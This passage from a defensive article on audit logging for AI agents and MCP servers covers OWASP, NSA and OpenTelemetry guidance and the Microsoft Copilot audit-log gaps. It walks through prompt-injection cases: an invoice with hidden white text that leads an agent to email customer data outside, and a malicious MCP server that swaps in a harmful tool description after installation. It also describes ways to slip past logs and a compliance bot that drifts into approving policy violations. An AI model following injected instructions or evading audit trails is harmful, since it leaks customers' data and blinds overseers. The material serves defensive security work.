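OWASP's MCP list, which is still in beta, does have a logging category, MCP08:2025 (Lack of Audit and Telemetry). The entry is unfinished, and its references section contains only the placeholder "abc".

OWASP argues that MCP systems retrieve data, run tools and make decisions with very little human involvement. If an agent exports a customer database and the software keeps no record, possibly nobody knows, whereas an employee who exported it would at least know. Without a record, the organisation can't trace the cause of an incident or check whether a decision came from valid sources. In MCP08, OWASP asks for structured, tamper-evident records of every action, with fields such as the session and the tool used.

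In one of its scenarios, a developer turns off telemetry for a testing session and uses the agent to extract data about the company's pricing model. Because the developer is an authorised user, access checks might not block anything the agent does. Without an audit trail, nobody can establish who was responsible.

This failure needs different protection than never having set up logging does. MCP08 recommends requiring two people to approve any deletion of logs or change to how long the company keeps them. A company would need to extend that rule to switching logging off, or the developer could avoid it by not creating any logs to delete. The entry also recommends that operators look for periods when the system was in use but produced no log entries. An alert for such gaps could catch the developer if it ran on a system the developer couldn't turn off.

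Another scenario has no attacker. A compliance bot, which approves or rejects actions under company policy, changes gradually over several rounds of retraining until it approves actions that break the policy. An audit reveals the problem months later.

For cases like this, OWASP recommends recording a baseline of normal behaviour and flagging departures from it. It also recommends updating the baseline regularly, which could hide the problem here. If the bot approves slightly more each month and the operator updates the baseline to match, no single month looks unusual. A fixed set of test cases with known correct answers would detect the drift more reliably, because those answers wouldn't change with the bot's behaviour.

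### What the NSA found

The US National Security Agency reached a similar view of MCP in guidance it announced on 20 May (NSA, 2026). *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (NSA, 2026) says that many implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational metadata. The agency gives no figure for "many" and cites no survey, so the finding is hard to check. It attributes the problem to MCP's specification, which contains only basic guidance on logging and leaves developers to define their own audit requirements.

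The agency wants MCP logs to link actions across sessions and to help detect authorisation failures and repeated or malformed requests. It recommends recording every use of a tool or model, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. Exact parameters help investigators, but OWASP's LLM list includes tool-call arguments among the channels through which data can leak. A refund request might contain a customer's name and bank details. MCP08 suggests encrypting such fields individually, so the shop could keep the values without showing them to everyone who reads the log.

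Better logging can't supply every fact an investigator needs. MCP doesn't define how to connect a session to an identity, and the NSA says many implementations omit authentication. A server without authentication could log every call in order and still not show who made them.

Researchers demonstrated another gap by connecting an MCP client, the software that links a model to MCP servers, to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions manipulated the client into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages. To avoid suspicion, the server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use.

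The WhatsApp server's log might show only a request from a client with valid access. A record of the client's tool calls and their parameters would help more, but it still might not explain why the client made the request. To learn why, investigators would need the tool description the model read at the time, because the one the user approved at installation was harmless.

NSA also describes attackers who ran arbitrary commands by sending malformed parameters to open-source MCP agents. It attributes their success to a lack of "contextual validation and logging". It seems wrong to treat the two as equal causes, because validation could have blocked the commands, while logging would at most have let the operator see that somebody was running them.

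### Whether logging should have its own category

Several entries on the LLM list already describe missing controls. Improper Output Handling is a failure to validate output, and Unbounded Consumption is largely a failure to set limits. The main objection to a separate logging category, which critics of the web list raised in 2017, is that a list of risks becomes less clear if it also ranks missing controls. That objection isn't decisive for the LLM list, given its existing entries.

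Still, an attacker can't use missing logs to get access to anything, whereas those failures can give access directly, as when unvalidated output lets an attacker run code on a server. Missing logs give the attacker more time before detection, and the value of that time depends on the rest of the attack. Voters ranking missing logs against prompt injection would have to guess how often each attack succeeds and how much longer it would go undetected without logs.

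Logging advice in individual entries can also be more specific than advice in a general category. Operators need token counts for each account for Unbounded Consumption and a history of tool calls for Excessive Agency. General advice to log more might lead developers to record everything, which would increase the risk of disclosure.

The case for a separate logging category rests on how organisations use these lists. Respan notes that organisations map controls, test suites and security questionnaires to the lists' identifiers. If a questionnaire has one row for each of the ten LLM risks, a supplier can complete it without saying whether anyone would notice an attack. Logging is easy to overlook as the seventh mitigation in one entry.

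A team that also works through OWASP's web list will find the logging category there, but the LLM list does little to direct the team to it. The LLM list's 2026 edition has an appendix that maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks. Invicti names all nine, which include the agentic list and the CWE catalogue but not the web list or the MCP list. The appendix therefore doesn't point readers to the web list's logging category or to MCP08.

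OWASP's decision to leave logging out of the ten LLM risks looks reasonable, but the appendix should refer to the web and MCP lists. That would make logging harder to miss without displacing another risk. The argument for a separate entry is stronger for MCP, because the specification leaves auditing to each developer and a company may connect servers from many developers. The company therefore has to check whether each server keeps useful records. MCP08 recommends doing this through audit drills, in which investigators try to reconstruct events from the logs.

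## What to log, worked through with OWASP's AI verification standard

OWASP's LLM list has no entry for logging, but chapter 12 of OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* covers monitoring, logging and anomaly detection. AISVS has 191 requirements that a tester can check individually. OWASP suggests that buyers cite specific requirements when they evaluate a vendor, so a security questionnaire based on AISVS would cover logging.

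### Levels and numbering

Each requirement has a level from 1 to 3. Level 1 contains baseline controls for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attackers. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. The online shop's refund agent belongs at Level 2 because it handles personal data and moves money.

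A March 2026 draft, preserved in a partly Japanese edition as *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, sets logging requirements at three levels. At Level 1, operators log basic facts about each exchange, encrypt the logs, restrict access to them and redact sensitive data. Level 2 adds a structured format that different tools can read and protection against tampering. An internal tool could therefore meet Level 1 even if an administrator could rewrite its logs unnoticed. Level 3 adds analysis of whole conversations to detect attacks in which no single message looks malicious.

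This chapter was number 13 in the draft, and in June OWASP moved logging requirements into it from other chapters. Version 1.0 has only twelve chapters, so a reference to "13.1.1" matches nothing in it. OWASP recommends including the version in every reference, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, which requires agents' credentials to rotate on a schedule. The draft is still a useful guide to what a log record can contain, but a company preparing for an assessment needs the released wording.

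Each requirement begins with "Verify that", so it should suggest a test. The draft's 13.1.1 requires logs to contain about ten fields per exchange and, by default, no prompt or response text. A tester could send the agent a message containing an invented word, check the record for the fields, and then search the logs for the word. That search should include error logs, because developers often print the whole request there when something breaks.

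### The fields, by the question they answer

Under ASVS, OWASP's older standard for ordinary applications, each log entry should show when and where an event happened, who was involved and what they did, according to the Japanese edition of its logging chapter, *セキュリティログ記録とエラー処理*. Logs for an AI system need to record more, because two identical requests can lead to different actions depending on what else the model read.

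The table compares the AISVS draft with OpenTelemetry's conventions and with the seven essential fields in OWASP's MCP08 entry, *Lack of Audit and Telemetry* (2025). In OpenTelemetry's conventions, "opt-in" fields are off by default.

| Question | AISVS draft, March 2026 | MCP08 | OpenTelemetry, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Timestamp | Timestamp | Start and duration of each step |
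| Who acted? | User, session | User (if applicable), agent, session | Agent, conversation |
| What ran? | Model version, system prompt version, provider, type of operation | Tool, parameters | Model, provider, settings, tool name; parameters opt-in |
| What came in? | Input hash | – | Messages and retrieved documents, both opt-in |
| What was decided? | Safety filter result, confidence score | – | Why the model stopped writing |
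| What came out? | – | Summary of the response | Model output and tool result, both opt-in |
| What did it cost? | Tokens in and out | – | Tokens in and out |

The AISVS draft's fields cover the exchange with the model, while MCP08's seven fields cover tool use. An operator who logs only one set will probably be unable to link what the model read to what the agent then did. However, the text surrounding MCP08's fields also calls for snapshots of the model's context.

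The log should record who acted, which with an agent usually means both the person who made the request and the agent that carried it out. OpenTelemetry's list of fields for a model call doesn't include the user, so the shop would have to add the customer's account. OpenTelemetry also leaves the conversation identifier to the developer when an application manages its own message history. The agent's identifier should stay the same when its credentials change. If the log identified the agent only by its current key, it would appear to show a new agent after every key rotation.

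The draft's list of what to log includes the version of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software sends with every request. Developers use this prompt to steer the model, and changing one sentence can alter an agent's behaviour even if the model and code stay the same. The provider field may name "openai" when another company runs the model, because many companies offer models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's. OpenTelemetry suggests using the model names and the server's address to identify the system actually in use.

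For an agent, logging the tool and its parameters matters at least as much as logging the model. A customer search is routine in a support department, but a search for every customer who spent over £500 may not be, and only the parameters distinguish the two.

A logged hash of an input can confirm that a text someone still has is the one the model received, but it can't recover a text that nobody kept. Searching for the hash of a known attack will also miss a copy with an extra comma. Hashes don't make predictable inputs anonymous either. If an input was one of a million possible account numbers, anyone with the hash can compare it with the hashes of all million. Including a secret key in the calculation stops people who don't have the key from doing this.

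OWASP's AI Exchange, an online guide to AI security, has more detailed advice on logging retrieved documents under a control called "monitor use". The log should include the identifiers and hashes of the passages that reached the model, each passage's rank in the search results, and the identity and filters used for the search. An investigator can then check whether a wrong answer came from a document or the model made it up, and whether the search returned something the user had no right to see. OpenTelemetry's optional record of a retrieved document requires only an identifier and a relevance score. If somebody edits the document later, an investigator can't tell from that record which version the model received.

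The log should record decisions, including those of the safety filter, a program that checks a model's inputs and outputs and can block them. It should include the requests the filter passed as well as those it blocked, since otherwise nobody can tell a passed request from one that never reached the filter. OWASP also wants records of each permission check, with a short reason, and of whether a human approved an action or the agent took it alone.

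The draft's confidence score suits a classifier that rates a photo as 92 per cent likely to show a damaged parcel. It suits a chat model less well, because a long answer has no single obvious score. Elsewhere in the AI Exchange, OWASP advises hiding such scores from users because attackers can use them to refine their attempts, so the log may contain a score that the user never saw.

Cost is the easiest thing to log, because token counts take up only a few bytes and contain no customer text. The draft standard calls for Level 2 systems to count tokens by user, session, feature and team, and to alert on unusual ratios of output to input. A typical support answer might use 4,000 tokens of input and 200 of output, a ratio of 0.05. If the agent writes 4,000 tokens from the same amount of input, the ratio is twenty times higher. The agent might be translating a letter or copying out a customer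 list, so the ratio only identifies a session that deserves a closer look.

### The status of OpenTelemetry's format

OpenTelemetry hasn't finished its conventions for generative AI. Its page *Generative AI semantic conventions* now contains only a notice that they have moved to a separate repository. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), they moved in June 2026, and the new repository still had no official release on 21 August. The conventions have the status "Development". Wang works for TrueFoundry, which sells software that exports this kind of telemetry, but he gives the cautious advice to adopt the format and keep track of the version.

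The version matters for security because field names can change. OpenTelemetry recommends that existing software keep using the old fields by default and switch only when a developer opts in, so two services at one company can use different names for the same fact. If a monitoring rule looks for the old name and a developer upgrades one service, the rule may stop matching that service's records without an error. Testing alerts after each upgrade with an event that should trigger them would reveal the problem.

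### From an email back to an invoice

Suppose the online shop also has a support agent that helps its employees with tickets and can search customer records and send email. An attacker posing as a supplier emails the shop an invoice, and the ticket software attaches the PDF to ticket 5518. In white text on a white background, the attacker has included instructions for whoever processes the invoice to look up customers with large recent orders and send their details to an outside address.

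Two days later an employee opens the ticket and clicks a button labelled "Summarise". The agent reads the invoice, follows the hidden instructions and gives the employee an ordinary summary. The web server's log contains one line about all this:

```
10.0.4.17 - employee17 [06/Oct/2026:14:02:19 +0000] "POST /tickets/5518/summary HTTP/1.1" 200 612
```

From left to right, the line shows the employee's network address and account, the time, the page requested, a code for success (200) and the size of the reply in bytes. Every successful summary produces a line like it. The customer search and the email don't appear because the agent made those requests from the shop's own systems, without going through the web server. The line would point anyone who examined it to the employee.

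A trace of the same request could contain six records, all with the same trace identifier:

| | Time | Step | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:19 | Request | Employee, session, agent version, hash of the employee's message, identifier and hash of the invoice |
| 2 | 14:02:20 | Model call | Model version, system prompt version 31, safety filter passed, 3,900 tokens in and 60 out, customer search requested |
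| 3 | 14:02:23 | Customer search | Orders over £500 since 1 September, 40 customers returned, their customer numbers, no approval required |
| 4 | 14:02:24 | Model call | Safety filter passed, 6,360 tokens in and 2,500 out, email requested |
| 5 | 14:02:56 | Email | Outside recipient, message number from the mail server, no approval required |
| 6 | 14:02:57 | Model call | 8,880 tokens in and 120 out, summary returned to the employee |

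Two weeks later, somebody reviewing outgoing mail notices a message from the agent to an unfamiliar address. An investigator could work backwards like this:

1. The mail server's log has the message number, which also appears in record 5.
2. The trace identifier in record 5 brings up the other five records. According to record 4, the model requested the email.
3. Record 3 contains a search for 40 customers, which a summary of one invoice doesn't need. Their customer numbers tell the shop whom to notify.
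4. Record 1 lists what the agent received from outside: the employee's message and the invoice. The hash of the message matches the fixed text that the "Summarise" button sends, so the employee didn't type a request for customer data.
5. The investigator opens the stored invoice, confirms that its hash matches record 1, and finds the white text. The ticket software's own record of the attachment has the sender's address and the time it arrived.

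The hidden text and the matching actions strongly suggest that the text caused the actions, but they don't quite prove it, because the records can't show why the model chose those actions. The investigator could run the agent on the invoice several more times with a fake email tool and see how often it tries to send the data.

This attack resembles OWASP's scenario of a malicious PDF, in which investigators had nothing to examine. Investigators here would have little more if the shop used OpenTelemetry's default settings. The trace would show three model calls, a customer search and an email, but it would leave out the search terms, the recipient, the result and the invoice, which are opt-in. An investigator could match the email to the trace only by time, which is unreliable if the agent handles dozens of tickets a minute.

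The shop doesn't need to store every parameter in readable form, because OWASP accepts hashed or summarised ones. A keyed hash of the recipient's address would work here, since the investigator already has the address from the mail server and can hash it for comparison. The customer numbers in record 3 should stay readable, or at least recoverable, because the shop couldn't tell from a count of 40 which customers to warn.

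If another company ran the customer search on its own MCP server, its records would join the trace only if the request carried the trace identifier. OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP cover this, but Wang warns that not every MCP implementation follows them. Without the identifier, the investigator has to match the two companies' records by time, so their clocks have to agree. If the mail server's clock were two minutes slow, the email would appear to have been sent before the employee clicked the button. ASVS requires applications to synchronise their clocks for this kind of investigation.

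### Whether to keep the text

The investigation succeeded because the invoice was still attached to the ticket. If the instructions had been on a web page the attacker later took down, record 1 would contain the hash of a text that no longer existed. The investigator would know which page the agent had read and what the agent did next, but not what instructions the page had contained.

The AISVS draft accepts this risk to protect privacy. Requirement 13.1.1 (Level 1) keeps prompts and responses out of the log by default. Requirement 13.1.8 (Level 2) has operators record them in full only when they detect a security event, such as a suspected prompt injection, or when explicit user consent and a documented legal basis require it.

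Other projects have the same default. OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for leaving text out: storage cost, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, doesn't log prompts and answers until the customer turns that logging on, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a set of practice questions. Amazon's general audit log still records who called which model and when. In the Drupal project, which makes software for building websites, a contributor named murz argued for the change purely on size in *Disable logging raw AI input and output by default*, which describes a long prompt producing a "huge log record".

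Privacy is a good reason for the default, especially with agents, because software often resends the whole conversation to the model at every call. In the invoice example, a log of all the text would contain the 40 customers' details six times: in the search result, in the input and output of the second model call, in the parameters of the email, and twice in the input of the third call. The shop would have copied the stolen data into a system that its developers may consult every day.

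MCP08, by contrast, lists uncaptured prompt contents among the signs of a vulnerable system, along with privacy concerns that led to "overly broad log suppression instead of redaction or anonymization". The two OWASP projects thus give developers different advice on the same question, although one text is an early draft and the other is in beta.

The draft's approach is weak because it relies on detecting attacks as they happen. Suppose attackers send the agent 100 injections and the filter catches 90. The shop then has the full text of the 90 attacks it blocked but not of the 10 that got through, which are the ones it needs to investigate. The shop also can't search old conversations for attack techniques discovered later. In the invoice example, the safety filter passed the first two model calls, so nothing would have triggered a full record.

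A rule about outside emails could have flagged record 5, but by then the software might have discarded the text of the earlier steps. Holding a session's text in memory until the session ends would cover this case with little overhead, but it wouldn't help with an attack that somebody notices two weeks later.

#### Redaction

Under the draft's 13.1.4, software removes or masks personal data, credentials and proprietary information before it writes to the log. This works best for data with a fixed pattern, such as card numbers, and less well for details in free text, such as a customer mentioning an illness in a complaint. Redacted logs are still useful against prompt injection, because the attacker's instructions are mostly not personal data and would remain in the log.

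However, a rule that removes customers' email addresses would probably remove the attacker's address too. Replacing each address with a consistent code avoids this problem. The investigator couldn't read the address in the log, but could see that the address in the invoice and the recipient of the email had the same code. MCP08 recommends such codes for user identifiers.

#### Short-lived buffers

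The operator can also keep prompts and answers for a short time and the other records for much longer. Wolfia offers a template answer for suppliers whose customers ask whether they log AI interactions. In it, the supplier keeps records of who used which feature and model in the audit trail for a year, and puts prompts and answers in encrypted storage with a "short retention window".

How much this helps depends on the length of the window, which the excerpted answer describes only as "short". A 30-day buffer would have been enough for the invoice, which was discovered after two weeks. It would not have been enough for the average breach in the figures OWASP cited for 2016, which was discovered after 191 days. An operator can improve the odds of keeping the evidence by having every alert copy the affected session out of the buffer before the text expires, but the text of an attack that triggers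 no alert will still be lost.

#### Separate encrypted storage

For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing message text outside the telemetry and putting only a reference to it in the trace. Developers can then use traces to fix slow responses without access to customers' messages. An investigator follows the reference and uses separate permissions to read the text.

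OpenTelemetry hasn't yet documented a common way to write these references, so each company has to design its own. Sampling can also break the link. Many telemetry systems keep only a fraction of traces to save space, but OpenTelemetry says the software that uploads text should run even when the system discards the trace. If the shop kept one trace in ten, there would be a 90 per cent chance that it had stored the invoice session's text without the records that lead to it. Traces of agents that can send email or move money should be exempt from sampling.

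Separate storage seems best for an agent like this one, with redaction applied first and a limited retention period. The draft's default leaves too little evidence when an agent reads material from strangers and can send data out of the company. Indirect attacks are most likely to come in documents from outside, like the invoice, so the shop could keep unaltered copies of those documents for as long as it keeps the records that refer to them. It could delete employees' and customers' own messages much earlier.

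#### How much space it takes

Suppose the shop's agents handle 100,000 sessions a day and each session produces six records of 1 KB. Those records take up 0.6 GB a day. If the text of a session takes up 40 KB, keeping all of it adds 4 GB a day.

| | Per session | Per day | Stored at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records without text, kept for a year | 6 KB | 0.6 GB | 219 GB |
| Text, kept for 30 days | 40 KB | 4 GB | 120 GB |
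| Text, kept for a year | 40 KB | 4 GB | 1,460 GB |

At this scale, a year of text would fit on one hard drive, so disk space alone is a weak reason not to keep it. Searching and indexing the text cost more than storing it, and monitoring vendors often charge by volume.

The estimate also assumes that the shop stores each piece of text once. The invoice session had reached about 9,000 tokens by the last model call, or 36 KB at roughly four characters per token. But the three calls together used 21,820 tokens of input and output, because each call repeated the conversation so far. Logging every call in full would take about 87 KB for this session, and an agent that took thirty steps would repeat far more text.

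### Changes outside live use

Record 2 shows that system prompt version 31 was in use, but that helps little unless the shop kept version 31 and knows who introduced it. The AI Exchange therefore recommends tracking events that don't belong to any request, including new or withdrawn model versions, changes to prompts, and changes to detection mechanisms or safeguards. OWASP points out that such a change can itself be a sign of compromise, so the investigator would want to know if somebody had loosened the safety filter the day before the invoice arrived.

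A useful entry includes the old and new values, the time, the person or program that made the change, and whoever approved it. These entries are rare compared with live traffic, so the shop can keep them in full for years. System prompts also rarely contain customer data, but developers sometimes put passwords or keys in them and should remove these before storing the prompts.

Changes to permissions also need to be logged. In the trace, records 3 and 5 both contain "no approval required". The investigator will ask when the agent got the right to email strangers without approval, and the answer may be that a developer granted it for a test in July and forgot to revoke it. The trace shows only that the permission was in force in October. The investigator can find out when it was granted from the log of permission changes, provided that the log covers the agent's accounts as well as those of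 employees.

Training data records let the shop trace in the opposite direction, from a document to the models trained on it. Suppose the shop trains its model further each month on old support tickets. After the incident, it needs to know whether ticket 5518, which contained the hidden instructions, was in October's batch. If it kept a list of the documents in each batch, with their hashes and sources, it could check in minutes and identify the model versions to withdraw. Otherwise, it would have to search the training files, if it still had them, or retrain the model to be safe.

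Some agents also keep a memory, which consists of notes they store in one session and read in later ones. If the invoice had contained an instruction to remember that all refund confirmations should also go to an outside address, the damage might have begun a month later, in sessions where the agent never opened the invoice. Traces of those sessions would lead back only to the note. OWASP recommends logging each write to memory with its source, the agent or session that made it, the time, and a hash or summary of the content. With that entry, the investigator could trace the note to the session that wrote it, and then to ticket 5518.

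## Missing entries in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

The invoice investigation worked because each step had left a record, but Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's own emails and documents, did not always leave one. In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that under some conditions Copilot used a file's contents in an answer without the file appearing in the customer's audit log. He describes the case in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

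According to Microsoft's documentation, the record of a Copilot conversation contains references to all files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed. Each reference can include the file's name and location, its sensitivity label, and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in it. If a reference is missing, so are those details, and a rule that alerts on files labelled confidential would have nothing to match.

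Accounts differ on how much was missing. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* describes a log with no entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry that lacked the file's name, and heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry. The difference matters when checking old logs, because an entry without a file name is still evidence that a conversation took place.

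Triggering the flaw took no technical skill and could happen by accident. Korman noticed it while testing a Pistachio feature that relied on the log. He concludes that the log of any organisation with Copilot licences is "probably wrong", but neither he nor Microsoft has published a count of affected conversations. The flaw gave nobody access to new files, since Copilot can read only what the signed-in user can. The main risk was therefore an employee misusing legitimate access, or an intruder using an employee's account.

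### From the first report to the fix

Michael Bargury of Zenity had raised the problem a year earlier, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) reports that he said attackers could use Copilot to extract data without producing logs. Bargury also said that Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, knew of his presentations, though the engineers responsible for the audit log may not have. Korman learned of the talk later and thinks Bargury had described the same flaw.

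| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Bargury describes the problem at Black Hat |
| 4 July 2025 | Korman finds the flaw and reports it to Microsoft |
| 7 July | Microsoft sets the report's status to "reproducing" |
| 10 July | Korman notices that Copilot's behaviour has changed, though the status has not |
| 2 August | Microsoft tells him that the full fix is due on 17 August and that he may publish from 18 August |
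| 14 August | Microsoft tells him it has no plans to disclose the flaw |
| 17 August | Microsoft completes the fix |
| 19 August | Korman's article appears |

heise online writes that Microsoft knew about the flaw for months, which is right only if Bargury's talk counts as notice. Korman's report preceded the full fix by 44 days. On 22 August, Office 365 for IT Pros published a retest in which the audit record listed the files Copilot had used. It was a single test, so it supports the fix without showing that the log was now complete in every case.

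### Whether Microsoft should have told its customers

Korman quotes or summarises the messages in which Microsoft gave its reasons. When he asked for a CVE number, the company replied that it assigns them when customers need to take action, and that it would install this fix itself. Korman pointed out that this wasn't its policy. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft had promised CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act. Microsoft then explained that it had rated this flaw "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that this fits the policy but thinks the policy is wrong.

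The CVE programme's rules, which Microsoft quoted in that same announcement, support him. Under them, a company should disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires "action or risk assessment" by others. Copilot customers had nothing to install, but they did have to assess a risk and decide, for example, whether to reopen an investigation that had relied on the log. The wording is "should", so Microsoft had some discretion. But it had already given customers a way to filter out CVEs that require no action, so publishing one more would barely have inconvenienced those who weren't interested.

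Microsoft could also have written to its customers without issuing a CVE. Korman reports no explanation from Microsoft for its decision not to notify them at all. It was sensible to keep quiet before the fix, because publicity would have taught people how to avoid the log. That reason no longer applied once Microsoft allowed Korman to publish.

Microsoft had handled another logging failure differently the year before. On 2 September 2024, a bug in its internal monitoring software began to interrupt the upload of log data from several cloud services, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Microsoft privately notified affected customers and told them when the problem began and which services were involved. It told Cybersecurity Dive that it had contacted all of them, though the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had heard nothing.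 Customers who got the notice could treat their logs from those weeks as unreliable, but Copilot customers were given no dates.

Late notice also reduces the evidence available. Microsoft keeps these audit logs for 180 days by default, so a customer who first read about the flaw on 19 August 2025 could search back only to about 20 February. Any trace of a conversation from the months after Bargury's talk would already have expired.

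### An employee who leaves with the price list

Korman gives the example of someone who takes files before leaving to start a competitor. Suppose a buyer at the online shop resigns in July 2025 to join a rival. Her job gives her access to a confidential list of suppliers' prices. In her last week, she has Copilot summarise the list and copies the summary into her own notes. Because of the flaw, the list doesn't appear in the log.

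In August the shop's security team searches the log for the price list and finds entries for her colleagues but none for her. The log does contain her downloads of other files and several Copilot conversations with named files, so it appears to have been working. The team concludes that she never opened the list that week, closes the case and doesn't warn the suppliers.

If the log had been down that week, the team would have found no entries for anyone and known to look elsewhere, for example on her laptop or in her email. When an entry is missing among normal ones, the team has no reason to look elsewhere and takes the absence as evidence that nothing happened.

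How much an absence proves depends on how likely the log was to contain the event. Say the team starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that she read the list through Copilot, and believes the log catches 99 per cent of such reads. Finding no entry lowers the chance to

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 1 per cent.

During a known outage, the entry would be missing whether or not she had read the list, so the estimate would stay at 50 per cent. If she knew how to keep the file out of the log, the estimate should also stay at 50 per cent, but the team doesn't know about the flaw and lowers it to 1 per cent.

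The flaw could also hurt an innocent employee. If the buyer had never accessed the list, the log would have been her best evidence of that, but it lost most of its value once the flaw became public.

After reading Korman's article, the team could look for the former employee's Copilot conversations that have no files attached. Some will be harmless, because a request to reword a sentence may need no file. Microsoft also keeps compliance records of Copilot conversations in the user's mailbox, and Office 365 for IT Pros describes decoding the full answer from such a record. If the shop hadn't deleted her mailbox when she left, an answer full of supplier prices would show that Copilot had given them to her.

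### Completeness and integrity

heise online's headline calls the access logs "falsified", but Korman didn't find that anyone had altered a record. The file's name never got into the log in the first place. A log is complete if it contains every event it should. It has integrity if nobody has changed or removed a record since the software wrote it. The Copilot flaw was a failure of completeness, and the usual protections for logs address integrity.

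One of these is a hash chain, in which the hash of each record also covers the hash before it:

1. The software calculates a hash of the first record and stores it alongside.
2. It joins the second record to the first hash and calculates a hash of the two together.
3. It joins the third record to the second hash, and so on.
4. To check the log, an auditor repeats the calculations from the beginning and compares the results with the stored hashes.

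A real hash function such as SHA-256 is too long to work by hand, so take a toy one: multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number of files in the record, and keep the last two digits. The chain starts from 00. These are three daily records of the files that Copilot read for the buyer:

| Record | Files listed | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 7 × 0 + 2 = 2 | 02 |
| Tuesday | 5 | 7 × 2 + 5 = 19 | 19 |
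| Wednesday | 0 | 7 × 19 + 0 = 133 | 33 |

Suppose a friend of hers in the IT department changes Tuesday's 5 to a 1. The auditor calculates 7 × 2 + 1 = 15, which doesn't match the stored 19. If the friend replaces the 19 with 15, Tuesday's record passes, but Wednesday's hash now comes to 7 × 15 + 0 = 105, whose last two digits are 05, not the stored 33. Deleting Tuesday's record wouldn't work either, because Wednesday's hash would then come to 14.

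The friend could still recalculate every hash from Tuesday onwards. The shop should therefore regularly copy the latest hash to a place that IT staff can't change. An auditor with a copy of the 33 would notice that the rewritten chain ends in 05. The copy also reveals the removal of the last record, which the remaining chain can't show. (The toy function is easy to fool, since a Tuesday record with 105 files also gives 19. With a real one, finding such a substitute is impractical.)

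Write-once storage prevents tampering, whereas a chain only detects it. New records can be added, but nobody can change or delete them until a set period ends, so the friend couldn't have edited Tuesday's record.

Neither measure reveals the error in Wednesday's record. Copilot read the price list that day, so the record should list one file and the hash should be 34. But the software recorded no files and calculated a hash of 33 from that record. The auditor also gets 33, so the check passes, and write-once storage would preserve the wrong record for years. If the software had written no record for Wednesday, the chain would end with Tuesday's 19 and also pass. Numbering the records wouldn't reveal the omission, because the software numbers only the records it writes.

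### Checking for events that never reached the log

An operator needs evidence from outside the log to find a missing event. One source is the tool or data store that handled the request. If the shop's file store and its AI assistant each record every read by the assistant, a read that one fails to record will still appear in the other's log.

When Copilot reads a file for a user, the audit log records the Copilot conversation instead of the usual file-access event. Korman thinks this is correct, because the user didn't open the file directly. A separate event at the file store, naming Copilot as the reader and identifying the user it acted for, would have been just as accurate and would have given customers a second record to compare with the first.

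The operator then has to reconcile the two sets of records. If the file store logs 1,200 reads by the assistant in a day and the assistant logs 1,180, at least 20 reads are missing from the assistant's log, unless some were routine indexing for search. Equal totals can also mislead, because 20 duplicate entries would hide 20 missing ones. Matching individual reads by a shared request identifier avoids this problem and identifies the users and files involved.

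Reconciliation works only if the two records are independent. If the file store's log were a copy of what the assistant reported, the same fault would affect both. The store also can't record reads that happen elsewhere. Microsoft describes connectors that let other companies' AI tools copy files out of SharePoint, its file-storage service, and answer later questions from the copies. SharePoint could log the copying but not the later reads. In a paper promoting Copilot over its rivals, Microsoft asks those companies to log which files their tools access and to let customers export the logs, but customers need this from every supplier, including Microsoft.

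Operators can also test the log by performing actions it should record. In *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, Bertram (2026) recommends sending a harmless prompt through Copilot and confirming that it left a record. To test file-access logging, operators could have Copilot read a dummy file every day and set up an alert for when the entry doesn't arrive within a day.

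Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports four kinds of event missing from the log for Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of documented events. An attacker with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off its conversation logging and published the result without leaving a record of those changes. Because Copilot logs conversations only for signed-in users, the attacker could then have extracted the agent's data anonymously, also without a record.

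Datadog reported the gap on 2 September 2025, and all four events appeared when it retested in October. By 13 November two of them were missing again, including the one for turning off conversation logging. They later appeared only some of the time, and in March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. A company that tested only in October would have missed the later gaps.

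Detecting an intermittent fault also takes more than one test. If a log drops 10 per cent of events at random, a single test will miss the fault nine times out of ten. The chance that thirty tests all miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent.

Copilot logged ordinary requests correctly, so repeating the same test wouldn't have found the flaw Korman reported. Tests should vary the wording, the type of file and the application. But nobody can anticipate every condition, so reconciliation on real traffic matters more for this kind of flaw. It can find a missing read even if nobody has guessed the cause.

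A test can fail even when the log is working correctly. Datadog originally reported a fifth missing event, but Microsoft replied that the logging was working as intended and corrected the documentation. Bertram notes that prompt text can be invisible because the investigator lacks permission to read it, or because the user has no Exchange Online mailbox. The shop should run its tests from the accounts its investigators use, so that it discovers a missing permission before an incident.

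## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare: how long detection took

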